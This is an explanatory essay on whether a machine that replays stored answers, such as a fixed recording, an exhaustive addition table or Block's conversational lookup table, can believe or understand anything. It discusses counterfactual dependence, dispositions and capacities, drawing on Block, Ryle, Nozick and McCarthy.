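# Whether a machine that only replays recorded answers can understand or believe anything

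## The question and the machines it concerns

A machine can answer a question correctly by working out the answer or by replaying one that somebody stored in it beforehand. Since the 1950s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether a machine of the second kind could understand a question, or believe its own reply, if the stored replies were good enough. Most people's first reaction is that it could not. The dispute is over why not, and whether the reason would also rule out machines, or people, that nobody wants to rule out. Much of the dispute depends on what the machine would have done if someone had asked it something else.

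Suppose someone types three sums at a terminal, 3+4, 5+7 and 2+7, and the screen shows 7, 12 and 9. She types the same sums at two other terminals and gets the same replies, although the three terminals belong to quite different machines. Does any of the machines believe that 5+7 is 12? The replies cannot settle this, because they are the same for all three. Any difference that bears on the question must lie in how the machines produced the replies, or in what they would have replied to other sums.

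### Three machines that add, or seem to

All three machines accept two digits from 0 to 9 and print a number.

The *fixed recording* holds the sequence "7, 12, 9" and a pointer to the next item. When someone presses the enter key, it prints that item and advances the pointer. Typing digits has no effect on what it prints. Its three answers are correct only by luck, because the questions happened to be 3+4, 5+7 and 2+7.

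The *exhaustive table* holds 100 numbers, one for each pair from 0+0 to 9+9. If someone types 5+7, the machine goes to row 5, column 7, and prints the 12 stored there. The machine does no adding, because whoever filled in the table already did it. The pair 7+5 has its own entry, which also holds a 12.

The *computing machine* adds and carries in binary notation, where the columns stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1 instead of thousands, hundreds, tens and units. It writes 5 as 0101 and 7 as 0111, then adds them from right to left. The first column has 1 and 1, which make two, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The second column has 0, 1 and the carried 1, which also make two, so it again writes 0 and carries 1. The third has 1, 1 and the carried 1, which make three, so it writes 1 and carries 1. The last column has only the carried 1, so it writes 1. The result is 1100, which is 8+4, and the machine prints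 12.

The computing machine also relies on something like a table. Its rule for a single column has eight cases, one for each combination of two binary digits and a possible carry, and an engineer could build the rule as a list of eight lines. The computing machine uses the same eight lines in every column of every sum to produce all hundred answers, whereas the exhaustive table has a separate line for each answer.

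Now run the exchange again with a different first question.

| First question | Fixed recording | Exhaustive table | Computing machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3+5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 0+7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 9+9 | 7 | 18 | 18 |

A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened in a case that did not occur. For example, if the first question had been 3+5, the recording would still have printed 7. A response has *counterfactual dependence* on an input if at least some different inputs would have produced a different response. Not all of them have to, since 0+7 is also 7. The recording's response has no counterfactual dependence on the sum, because it would have printed 7 whatever the sum was.

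A machine's answers can depend on the questions and still all be wrong, as they would be if it always printed the sum plus one. A further notion, *counterfactual robustness*, is the range of inputs that did not occur but to which the machine would have responded suitably. There are 100 possible sums here, and hence a million possible exchanges of three sums. Eight sums come to 7, seven come to 12 and ten come to 9, so the recording's replies, "7, 12, 9", are right in 8 × 7 × 10 = 560 of those exchanges. The recording would therefore have answered correctly in 559 exchanges besides the one that took place, while the table and the computing machine would have done so in all the other 999,999.

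The adding machine needs only 100 entries however long the session lasts, because the right answer to 5+7 does not depend on earlier questions. But a suitable reply to a remark such as "and the one before that?" depends on the earlier remarks, so an exhaustive table for conversation needs an entry for every possible history of inputs up to some length. Even for the adding machine, a table arranged by history would need 100 entries for the first question, 10,000 for the second and a million for the third, or 1,010,100 in all. The conversational version is known in the literature as Blockhead, the humongous table program or the giant lookup table.

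### Dependence as a requirement and dependence as enough

The objection that the recording and the table only play back what somebody put into them combines two complaints, and only one of these applies to both machines.

Only the recording gives answers that do not depend on the questions. If believing something about sums requires answers that vary with the sums, the recording has no such beliefs, however it works inside. This objection does not apply to the table, which gives the same answers as the computing machine in all million exchanges, so its answers depend on the questions just as much. Anyone who denies belief to the table but allows it to some machine that computes has to point to something other than actual or possible answers.

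One question is whether a machine's answers must depend on what it is asked for it to believe or understand anything by them. Another is whether such dependence is enough. Many people would probably say yes to the first and no to the second, which is consistent. Confusing the two questions leads to mistakes, because showing that the recording believes nothing doesn't settle whether the table does. Even if the table were shown to believe nothing, that wouldn't make dependence irrelevant, since it could be necessary without being enough.

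The computing machine is in the example for contrast, and it need not believe anything. A pocket calculator adds and carries, but few people would say it believes that 3+5 is 8. A reason for denying that the table has beliefs is therefore a reason against stored answers in particular only if it does not apply equally to the calculator. The objection "It has no idea what a number is" applies to both, so it does not show that storing answers is what rules out belief.

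### Dispositions and the theories built on them

A *disposition* is a standing property that shows in what a thing would do under given conditions. A glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block defines a disposition, as a first approximation, as a possibly infinite set of conditionals of the form "if this input occurs, that output follows." By that definition even the fixed recording has dispositions, since it would print 7 first whatever the input, but it has no disposition to print the sum.

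A person's behaviour on one occasion can be a poor guide to their dispositions. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Michael Pelczar gives the case of an atheist who plays a religious believer on stage. During the play his words and gestures may match a real believer's, but offstage he would deny that God exists and the believer would not. When the recording happens to answer three sums correctly, it is in something like the actor's position. A large difference is that the actor has other beliefs, while the recording may have none.

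Dispositions can also mislead, because someone who knows that 3+5 is 8 may be paralysed or refuse to answer. Block therefore distinguishes a disposition from a *capacity*, which is described by conditionals that also mention internal states. For example, if a thing's output organs work and it has the right motives, a given input produces a given output. The requirement that answers depend on questions is more plausible as a claim about capacities, since otherwise a stroke that took away speech and movement would also take away every belief.

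*Behaviourism* about the mind is the view that having a mental state consists in having certain dispositions to behave. On this view, believing that 3+5 is 8 is, roughly, being disposed to say "8" when asked. An objection that Block credits to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach did much to discredit behaviourism. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take the one on offer only if she recognises it as an ice cream cone and has no stronger conflicting wish, such as a wish not to owe a favour. Likewise, someone who believes that 3+5 is 8 will say "8" if she takes the noise for a question, wants to help and sees no reason to lie. The behaviour a belief leads to depends on the person's other mental states, so one cannot specify that behaviour without mentioning those states too.

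*Functionalism* defines a mental state by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other mental states. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) illustrates the idea with a machine that sells a Coke for a dime or two nickels. The machine has two states. In the first, a dime produces a Coke, while a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine into the second state. In the second, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. Being in one of these states consists entirely of having these relations, so it makes no difference whether the mechanism uses levers or transistors. Block says that nobody thinks the machine wants a nickel, but the simplest functionalist theory defines people's mental states in the same way, with a vastly longer list of states.

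Block explains that a system's functional organisation at any given moment depends on both what it does and what it would have done with a different input or from a different state. A system could have such an organisation even if it existed only for an instant. Behaviourists and functionalists thus agree that how a machine would have answered sums it was never given can bear on what it is like now.

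Behaviourists and functionalists may disagree about the table. A strict behaviourist cannot rank the computing machine above it, because the two have the same dispositions to print numbers. A functionalist may be able to, if the steps between question and answer count. Pelczar divides functionalists on this point. Input-output functionalists, as he calls them, hold that any system with the input-output properties of a human brain has that brain's mental properties, whatever lies between input and output. Mainstream functionalists hold that the internal organisation matters too.

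### Storing, believing, knowing, understanding

Beliefs and desires are *intentional states*, mental states that are about something. The term has little to do with doing things on purpose. A belief that 3+5 is 8 is about numbers. The 8 in a table entry is also about a number, in a sense, but only because the people who wrote it and read it take it that way. The dispute is over whether the machine itself has any state that is about numbers.

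Storing information is plainly not enough for belief. A notebook can store the fact that 3+5 is 8, but it believes nothing. Still, storage may well be part of belief and memory. Block mentions Jerry Fodor's proposal that remembering something might consist in having stored a sentence-like object that expresses it. If that is right, the notebook lacks the other things that are needed, such as processes that consult the stored item, combine it with other items and act on the result. The exhaustive table comes a little closer than the notebook because it finds the entry by itself.

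Knowing requires more than believing. A person can believe that 5+7 is 13 but cannot know it, because it is false. What a thing knows or remembers may also depend on where its states came from, even if the way it works now does not. In Block's example, a man remembers his bar mitzvah. A newly made cell-for-cell duplicate of him works in exactly the same way inside, but it does not remember a bar mitzvah because it never had one.

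*Understanding* is a grasp of what a sentence means, or of why it is true, and someone can give suitable answers without it. Block points out that a person who speaks only English could memorise replies in Chinese and produce them at the right moments without understanding a word. She would still have a mind, since she believes that one sound is the right reply to another and may want to impress somebody. Saying that she does not understand her replies is a much weaker claim than saying that she has no beliefs at all, so an argument that a machine does not understand its answers may fall well short of showing that it believes nothing.

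Much of the literature speaks of *intelligence* instead of using any of these words. Block takes it to mean having thought or reason, not the cleverness that varies from person to person. He finds it plausible that intelligence in this sense consists in having beliefs, desires and similar states that change one another in certain ways. On that view, a machine with no such states is not intelligent, but a machine could have a few beliefs without being intelligent.

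### How the question arose

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed that a machine able to pass for a human being in typed conversation should count as thinking. The replaying machine came into philosophy as an objection to this proposal. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy remarked that a machine with a complete "dictionary" of responses would meet Turing's standard without doing what people ordinarily call thinking. Jack Copeland quotes the remark in his introduction to Turing's paper and adds that several philosophers rediscovered the objection, though Block usually gets the credit. According to McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, Block described a version in his 1978 paper to make a somewhat different point, and gave the first thorough analysis in 1981, with a table of every possible conversation of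 an hour or less. Block concluded that his machine had no intelligence, and McDermott reports that almost everyone who hears the argument agrees. Pelczar, however, maintains that a being with such a table for a brain would have the same beliefs as the person whose behaviour it reproduced.

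## Why answers must depend on questions

When someone types 3+4 at the fixed recording and presses enter, a 7 appears, but it would have appeared whatever digits she typed. The machine prints nothing until she presses the key, but the key press affects only when the 7 appears. A question must help to produce its answer, so this 7 is not an answer to her question. It is more like the "seven" of a man talking in his sleep while someone by the bed wonders aloud what 3+4 is.

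The recording's failure to answer questions does not by itself show that it has no beliefs. The sleeper's "seven" is not an answer either, but he does believe that 3+4 is 7, and would say so if someone woke him and asked. He has some state that would guide his answers to this sum and others. The only thing that changes in the recording is the position of its pointer, which depends on how many times someone has pressed enter, not on the sums. The recording therefore has no state that could be a belief about them.

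Because 3+4 is always 7, a person's belief that it is 7 should stay the same whatever anyone asks. But whether she states that belief must depend on the question. If she hears "3+5?", she says "eight" and doesn't mention what she believes about 3+4.

### Drill and skill

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) mentions a parrot that squawks "Socrates is mortal" just after somebody has stated premises from which this follows. A logician could have made the same remark at the same moment, but nobody calls the parrot logical. Ryle wanted to account for minds without hidden inner performances, such as a secret act of reasoning behind the logician's remark, so he explained the difference by what the speaker can and would do on other occasions.

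Ryle illustrates this with a soldier who hits a bull's eye. If the hit was marksmanship and not luck, the soldier can get on or near the bull's eye again when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. If his second shot goes wide, the next few will probably get closer. He can also tell the man beside him how much to allow for the wind. One hit is not enough to distinguish skill from luck, but a modest number of varied performances usually is. Ryle treats a drunkard's single brilliant chess move similarly. The spectators attribute it to luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he cannot describe the threat that his king was under.

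When the recording's "7, 12, 9" correctly answers a series of questions, it succeeds by luck, like a drunkard who happens to hit a target. If the next question were different, the recording would still play the same answer.

Ryle's own contrast between drill and training requires more than this, and it groups the computing machine with the recording. Drill produces habits, in which each performance copies the one before. Training produces skills, in which "one performance is modified by its predecessors." His examples of drill include a recruit who learns to slope arms and a child who learns the multiplication table. But the drilled child, unlike the recording, says 56 when asked for 7×8 and 48 when asked for 6×8. Within the range of the drill, her answers depend on the questions as fully as the exhaustive table's do, and hardly anyone would deny that she believes that 7×8 is 56. The computing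 machine never notices a mistake or improves, so it has no skill in Ryle's sense. It is like his well-regulated clock, which keeps good time without applying any standard to what it does. Ryle's point about the moving target is the part of his account that counts against the recording in particular, and it doesn't require learning or self-correction.

*Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg 2023) gives another reason not to rely on the word "habit". It argues that Ryle's division between skills and habits conflates two senses of acting automatically. People use the phrase to explain both how someone succeeded without paying attention and why a performance went wrong. An adult who says "twelve" to 5+7 without a thought acts automatically and gets it right. A driver who turns towards the office on a Sunday also acts automatically, but he does the usual thing when the circumstances call for something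 else. The recording is like the driver because it also carries on unchanged when the circumstances call for something different. Its lack of attention or effort isn't the objection, since the adult makes no effort either.

### Which other questions count

One can put a number on counterfactual robustness by fixing a set of inputs and taking the share of them that the machine would answer suitably:

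robustness over a set = inputs in the set with a suitable answer ÷ all inputs in the set

The recording "7, 12, 9" answers all three sums correctly in 560 of the million possible sessions of three sums, or 0.056%. The best possible recording is "9, 9, 9", because 9 is the most common sum of two digits, made by ten of the hundred pairs. It is correct in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sessions, or 0.1%. In sessions of ten questions, the best recording is completely correct in only one session in ten billion. If a machine does better than the best recording, its answers must depend on the sums.

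However, the figure depends heavily on the set. The next table gives the same recording's score on three sets, each built around the actual session (3+4, 5+7 and 2+7). The exhaustive table and the computing machine score 100% on all three.

| Set of sessions | Sessions in the set | Recording right throughout |
|---|---|---|
| The same three sums, with each pair of digits in either order | 8 | 8 (100%) |
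| One question changed, the other two kept | 297 | 22 (7.4%) |
| All sessions of three sums | 1,000,000 | 560 (0.056%) |

The perfect score in the top row doesn't show whether the machine's answers depend on the questions, because the right answers are "7, 12, 9" in all eight sessions. A set of sessions can show this only if the right answers differ between sessions.

A test of understanding cannot include every possible question. Nobody lives long enough to add two numbers of a trillion digits each. A person can do only finitely many of the infinitely many possible sums, so her share of the total is zero even if she knows how to add. Limiting the test to questions that people are likely to ask doesn't work as a general rule either. If an examiner sets 3+4, 5+7 and 2+7 every year, a recording of the answers will pass every year, even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

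Even a sensible list of sums leaves out most of what would show that someone believes that 5+7 is 12. Ryle observes that dispositions such as believing can be exercised in many different ways. A man who believes that the earth is round shows it by inferring, imagining and saying many things, and he need never repeat the sentence to himself. A skater who insists that the ice will bear his weight, but keeps to the edge and calls his children back from the middle, has doubts. Similarly, someone might show a belief about 5+7 by laying twelve places for five adults and seven children, or by protesting when a shopkeeper charges her for thirteen. None of the three machines can receive such inputs. Their scores measure how well they do one task, so a high score is weaker evidence of belief than it seems. A low score doesn't rule belief out, since a child who thinks that 5+7 is 13 has a belief about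 it.

There is also no obvious cut-off between machines without beliefs and machines with some. Suppose we replace every entry in an exhaustive addition table with 7, so that it is right for only eight of the hundred pairs, and then correct the other 92 entries one at a time. At the start, the machine's answers depend on the questions no more than a recording's do, and at the end it is the full table, but no single correction looks like it could give the machine its first belief. Someone might reply that belief comes in degrees, or sum by sum, so that the machine could have a belief about 5+7 once that entry is right. Either reply is compatible with the case against the recording, which is at the bottom of the scale. The boundary can be vague and still exist, but the requirement that answers depend on questions doesn't by itself settle how much dependence a believer needs.

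### Knowing and keeping up with the facts

Knowledge seems to require that answers depend on the facts as well as on the questions. Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of this requirement in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his account, S knows that p only if p is true, S believes that p, and S would not believe that p if p were false, a condition known as *sensitivity*. He also requires that S would still believe p in slightly different circumstances in which p remained true. Fred Dretske's account of information places a similar requirement on signals.

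Sensitivity cannot help to decide whether a machine has beliefs, because it applies only to beliefs that already exist. It requires that S would not believe that p if p were false. A stone meets this requirement for every p, because it believes nothing. If the last train did not leave at 11.40, for example, the stone would not believe that it did. The stone lacks knowledge because it fails the earlier condition, that S believes that p.

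Suppose an exhaustive table did have beliefs. In May, someone fills it with an answer to each question about railway departures, including 11.40 for the last train. In June, the railway moves that train to 11.15. The table's answers still depend on the questions, since it prints different times for the first and last trains, but it goes on printing 11.40 for the last train because nothing connects it with the railway. Even in May, when 11.40 was right, the table would have kept printing it if the railway had changed the time. By Nozick's test, it would therefore be hard to call the table's belief knowledge, even when it was correct.

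Block considers the objection that a machine that replays recorded conversation has the same weakness, since it could not discuss the latest events in the Middle East as a person would. He replies that a system can be intelligent without knowing any current events. The programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years, or update the recordings from time to time. His reply works equally well for belief. A traveller who comes home in July and still expects the 11.40 has a belief, but it is out of date.

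Anyone who relies on memory is much like the table. Most people would say that a woman who parked her car ten minutes ago knows where it is, even though she would still believe it was there if a thief had just taken it. Philosophers have used cases like this to argue that sensitivity, the requirement that you would not believe something if it were false, is too strict a condition for knowledge. The condition cannot count against a table that only does addition, because 5+7 could not have been anything but 12. The objection that stored answers go out of date therefore applies to knowledge of changeable facts and does not settle whether the table believes anything.

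### McCarthy's thermostat

Some writers ascribe beliefs more freely. In 1956 John McCarthy and Claude Shannon remarked that a dictionary of responses would not think in the ordinary sense, but McCarthy was later willing to say that thermostats have beliefs. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy 1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy ascribes only three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. It has no belief about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy admits that he says this partly to provoke, but he also has a serious argument for it.

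He holds that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription gives information only if it distinguishes the machine's present state from other states, such as its past or future states, the states of other machines, or "the state the machine would have in other conditions." The thermostat passes this test because it would be in a different state if the room were warmer.

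McCarthy judges the beliefs ascribed to a machine as a set. The beliefs should come from observation or communication, or follow from earlier beliefs, and they should be reasonably consistent. Along with the machine's goals, they should explain what it does. If a smaller set explains everything just as well, he prefers it, so he assigns no beliefs to a stone, which neither changes nor behaves.

By these criteria, the fixed recording has no beliefs about sums. When it prints its first item, it is in exactly the same state as it would be if the user had typed 9+9, so saying that it believes the sum is 7 does not distinguish one question from another. We can explain all its behaviour by saying that it prints the next item, without mentioning beliefs. It comes closer to meeting the criteria for believing that someone has pressed enter twice, because its pointer keeps track of that, but that belief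 would be about key presses rather than sums.

Most of McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines concern convenience. An engineer often cannot observe a program's state directly, simulating the program may be a billion times too slow, and she may find a fault sooner by treating it as a false belief. He grants that people can understand a simple thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and he sees no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold". Readers who think convenience is a poor guide to what a thing really believes can reject his view that the thermostat has beliefs and still learn from his standard. It is about as lenient as any available, yet the recording fails it because the recording's state would have been the same whatever the sum.

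### Paralysis, masks and a device that never acts

The condition as stated so far, that different questions must produce different answers, is false if it refers only to behaviour. A completely paralysed woman cannot respond whether someone asks her for 3+4 or 3+5, but she may have beliefs about both. McCarthy gives the example of a thermostat whose wires to the furnace someone has cut. He would still say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so may help whoever has to repair it.

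Block's notion of a capacity allows for paralysis because its conditionals mention internal states as well as inputs. If the paralyzed woman's nerves and muscles worked and she wanted to reply, she would answer "eight" to the question "3+5?" The same kind of conditional covers Block's example of an intelligent being that pretends to be stupid because it thinks acting intelligently is against its interest. In a machine, the internal state may be as simple as having an unblown fuse.

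Block concedes that his account is sketchy about which internal states the conditionals may refer to. If they may refer to any state at all, the recording has the capacity to add, because it would print 8 in reply to 3+5 if it contained an adding circuit. The added conditions therefore need a limit. They may restore a working output, supply a motive or remove an obstacle, but they may not supply whatever fits answers to questions. Under this limit the recording lacks the capacity to add, because it would still print 7 in reply to 3+5 if every fuse were repaired.

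A glass packed in foam would not break if someone dropped it, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say that the packing *masks* its fragility. Masking is a problem for Ryle, who holds that to call glass brittle is just to say that it would fly into fragments if something struck it. Politeness can mask a belief in the same way. McCarthy remarks that he may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so.

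A masked machine can even show the right number. Suppose the computing machine's display has jammed at 7, and someone types 3+4. Inside, the machine adds 0011 to 0100 and gets 0111. The display shows 7, as it would for any other sum. The machine still has the capacity to add, but that capacity did not produce this 7, so the 7 is no more an answer than the recording's. Ryle asks whether the soldier has the skill and, if so, whether he used it on this shot. The paralysed woman has the capacity but cannot use it. The jammed machine does use its capacity, but this has no effect on the display.

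A harder case adapts an example that Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969 for a dispute about moral responsibility. A man named Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and will force him to do it if he seems about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never acts. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for what he did although he could not have done otherwise. In the adapted case, a small device attached to the computing machine monitors the addition and will change the result to 7 if it is about to be anything else. Someone types 3+4, the machine adds and carries, prints 7, and the device does nothing.

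If she had typed 3+5, the machine would also have printed 7. So its answer counterfactually depends on the sum no more than the recording's does, and this time the inner result doesn't depend on it either. Yet the machine added the two digits, just as it would have with no device attached. It would be strange if a device that did nothing could turn a calculated answer into a replay.

One way out is to change the question while holding the device idle. McCarthy's general treatment of counterfactuals permits this. Suppose a quantity *u* depends on *x*, *y* and *z*, with *u* = 3 when all three are 1, and *u* = 5 when *x* is 2 and the others are 1. Within a theory that treats the three as separate components, *u* would be 5 if *x* were 2. Someone may object that changing *x* in the real world would also change *y*, so *u* might not be 5. In the machine's case, *x* is the sum and *y* is the state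 of the device. Typing 3+5 in the real world would set the device off, but with the device held idle, the machine prints 8.

Nozick had to make a similar move. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well, but if he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her that he was fine. She would then falsely believe that he was well, so by the simple conditional she doesn't know that he is well even while she is looking at him. Nozick therefore asked only what she would have believed using the same method, looking, and ignored what she would have believed on hearsay.

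An opponent can object, with some force, that the device is part of the machine and that setting it aside is cheating. McCarthy himself says that such a counterfactual has a definite meaning only within a theory that divides the world into components, and people may disagree about whether to accept the division. The division is easy to defend in the adding machine, because the device contributed nothing to the addition that took place. In a brain, it might be much less clear which parts contribute nothing. Idle parts can also seem to add robustness, whereas the device removes it, and they come up in that role in arguments about removing machinery from a running system. None of this helps the case for the fixed recording, because setting aside its parts one at a time reveals no hidden dependence on the sum.

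The condition that survives is that a system has beliefs about sums only if it has the capacity to respond in suitably different ways to a range of situations involving sums. This means its own workings would produce those responses if its outputs worked, it had suitable motives and nothing interfered. An output is an answer only if such a capacity produced it. The paralysed woman meets the condition for belief, and the machine with the blocking device meets the condition for giving an answer. The exhaustive table does too, for every sum anyone can type into it.

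## Block's table of every possible conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that a machine could hold a conversation by looking up each reply in a table, as one can add by looking up sums in the exhaustive addition table, and have no intelligence at all. If he is right, a machine could respond suitably to every input it might have received and still not think.

### The definition under attack

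Block starts from Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. If intelligence is defined as passing the test, a machine that passes by a fluke is intelligent. Defining it as a disposition to pass avoids this problem, but the result still depends on the judge, who might reject an intelligent machine because it writes like a machine, or be fooled by an unintelligent one. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, for example, is a program of about 200 lines that imitates a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

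Block therefore removes the judge from the definition. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone can say in purely behavioural terms what makes a reply *sensible*, given the conversation so far. He doubts that anyone can, so this is a large concession to behaviourism.

Block then checks the definition of intelligence against the objections that had defeated behaviourist accounts of pain, belief and desire. Hilary Putnam had imagined "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. One can also imagine perfect pretenders, who show every sign of pain but feel none. So no behavioural disposition is either necessary or sufficient for pain. Only the objection to necessity carries over to intelligence. An intelligent being might always act stupid, but it is hard to see how a stupid being could act intelligent perfectly, since such a pretence would seem to take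 intelligence. Chisholm and Geach's objection, that behaviour depends on a person's other mental states, also fails to show that the disposition is insufficient for intelligence. An overwhelming wish to seem in pain can produce groans without pain, but a wish to seem intelligent doesn't produce intelligent conversation.

That leaves intelligent beings who are paralysed or play dumb, and Block accommodates them by replacing the disposition with his notion of a capacity. His neo-Turing Test conception defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. The older objections do not refute this definition, so a counterexample would have to be a new kind of case, something that has the capacity but lacks intelligence.

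### How the machine works

Block calls a string of sentences *typable* if a human typist could type it in an hour or less. English has a finite number of words, so the number of typable strings is finite, although enormous. He calls a typable string *sensible* if it is a conversation in which the machine's side makes sense throughout. The judge's side need not make sense. If the judge types "Let's see you talk nonsense", even nonsense is a sensible reply. A large and clever team with a very large grant could in principle list all the sensible strings.

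The machine has this list on tape. Suppose the judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence. It repeats this process for the hour. The conversation keeps making sense despite the random choices, because each string the machine picks begins with the whole conversation so far and every string on the list makes sense to the end.

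A second version stores a tree instead of a list. The programmers write one sensible reply to every remark the judge could open with. Under each reply they put everything the judge could type next, again with one reply to each, and so on. A conversation is then a single path from the top of the tree to the bottom. Block suggests that the programmers imitate a particular person. In a later textbook chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, he chooses his Aunt Bubbles and imagines that her nephew has brought her to a teletype room to answer questions. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", the stored reply might be "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." If the judge then types a row of x's and y's, she might reply that her nephew had warned her about weird messages.

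The tree needs much less storage. If the judge can choose among *n* remarks at each of *k* turns, it holds

*n* + *n*² + … + *n*ᵏ replies.

With two possible remarks at each of three turns, a table with one entry for each sequence of remarks has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 entries. A list of every sensible conversation has to include every sensible reply as well as every remark, so with *n* possible remarks and *m* sensible replies at each of *k* turns, it holds (*n* × *m*)ᵏ strings. With two remarks, two replies and three turns, it holds 64.

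### Premises and conclusion

The argument against the definition has three premises, which cannot all be true:

1. Anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to every sequence of remarks is intelligent.
2. A table of sensible conversations is possible, at least logically, and would have this capacity.
3. The table would not be intelligent.

Block accepts the second and third premises and rejects the first. The third depends on intuition. His best-known statement of it is that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and in the later chapter he compares the machine to a jukebox, but neither comparison is an argument. Anyone who rejects the third premise, as Pelczar does, can keep the definition.

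Block thinks the intuition comes from the fact that a programmer thought of every clever remark the machine makes, for exactly that point in exactly that conversation. He compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies when there is an intelligent person at the other end. The radio has no capacity of its own to answer, because that person has to hear the question. The table does have this capacity, since it can reply without anyone who wrote the replies hearing the judge. If the radio were the only example, a defender of the definition could say that it fails the test once the person at the other end leaves.

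In a note, Block traces the intuition to the machine's extremely simple information processing. He also admits that intuitions about strange machines are easy to shift. William Lycan had pointed out that a molecule-sized visitor watching molecules bounce about in somebody's sensory cortex might find it absurd that this was crucial to anyone's experience. Lycan was defending a different imaginary creature, a robot run by many small people, but the warning applies to the table as well. One search through a tape looks mindless, but so would one event in a brain. If there is a difference, it is that billions of events in a brain combine to produce a single reply, whereas the machine only has to find the matching string.

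Refuting the definition doesn't establish *psychologism*, Block's name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. Block also needs two systems with the same behavioural capacities, only one of which is intelligent. He concedes that he doesn't quite have such a pair, because a table of sensible replies need not match the replies of any real person. He therefore has the programmers use a psychological or physiological theory of the aunt to work out exactly what she would say. The table would then give the same replies as the aunt, but only the aunt would be intelligent.

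The difference still may not lie in their processing, since they also differ in history. Block says in a note that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism* resists the conclusion in another way, agreeing that the machine lacks intelligence but denying that its inner processes are the reason.

### What this does to counterfactuals

The fixed recording fails because it would have given the same replies to other questions. The conversational table's replies depend on what the judge says. In the tree version, the table holds a set reply to every remark the judge might have made at any point in the hour. In the list version, chance picks the reply, so there may be no particular reply the machine would have given, but any reply it might have given would have been sensible. If the table still lacks intelligence, then being disposed to reply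 sensibly to any remark is not enough for intelligence. Requiring a capacity to reply sensibly instead of a disposition doesn't help, because the table has that capacity too, and needs only power and an intact fuse to exercise it.

Block extends the table to a robot to answer a possible objection, that the machine falls short only because it is limited to typing. A believer can show a belief about 5+7 by laying twelve places at dinner, which a machine with only a keyboard can't do. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send their brains a series of pictures, each a grid of black and white dots. A grid of a given size allows only a finite number of pictures, so in a given time the eyes can deliver only a finite number of sequences. An intelligent being could still have such senses, and programmers could in principle list every sequence they might deliver and store a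 suitable movement for each. A robot with that table could lay the twelve places.

Many philosophers who reject behaviourism, including Donald Davidson, have held that there can be no mental difference without some difference in behaviour or behavioural dispositions. Block says that the table refutes this view, and he credits Stephen White with pointing out to him how widespread it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that people often treat the example as a decisive objection to purely behavioural conditions for having a mind.

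The conclusion covers only what the table would do if its inputs were different. Functionalists also care about what would happen if one of its inner states were different.

### Chess by relay, and the charge of redefinition

One objection is that people judge intelligence by what a system can do, so Block changes the word's meaning when he adds a condition about the system's internal workings. He answers with a story about chess, which he had heard was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, waits for the reply, copies that back onto the first board, and continues this way. He seems to be a genius until the spectators learn how he does it. Block concludes that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that performance can mislead when it merely echoes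 somebody else's intelligence.

The story shows that people do ask how a performance came about, but its parallel with the table is weaker than it looks. Jones is like the radio because he depends on a live grandmaster. He would soon lose if he had to play one opponent alone, so a behaviourist can say that he never had the capacity to play brilliant chess. The table would pass every such test, so someone could accept that conclusion about Jones without accepting a similar one about the table.

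Block has a second answer, which doesn't depend on Jones. Following Putnam, he says that something can fit the usual picture of a kind of thing and turn out not to belong to it. Water is a colourless, tasteless liquid found in lakes, but a liquid that merely looked and tasted like it would not be water if it had a different chemical make-up. Someone who says so isn't changing the meaning of "water". This argument works for intelligence only if intelligent things share some underlying nature, but Block doesn't claim that they must all process information as people do. Suppose we trade, argue and watch films with Martians for years, and then their psychologists and ours discover that their minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they had never been intelligent. He objects to the table because its processing lacks a certain "richness", which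 may have to do with applying general principles to learning and problem solving. He admits that he cannot say much more about richness, but he argues that we could see that a definition of life covering paper clips was wrong without having a better definition.

### If people turned out to be tables

Block isn't sure what he would say if scientists discovered that human brains work by searching stored strings. If "intelligence" refers to whatever kind of processing goes on in people, he would have to admit that the table is intelligent. He doesn't think this damages his position, any more than asking "What if you turned out to be God?" damages an atheist's. The atheist can agree that God would exist in that case and still deny that God exists. Block is committed only to the claim that people don't in fact work this way, and he thinks it facetious to doubt it. His readers will easily think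 of replies to his arguments, and nobody supposes that someone stored both the arguments and the replies in their brains long ago.

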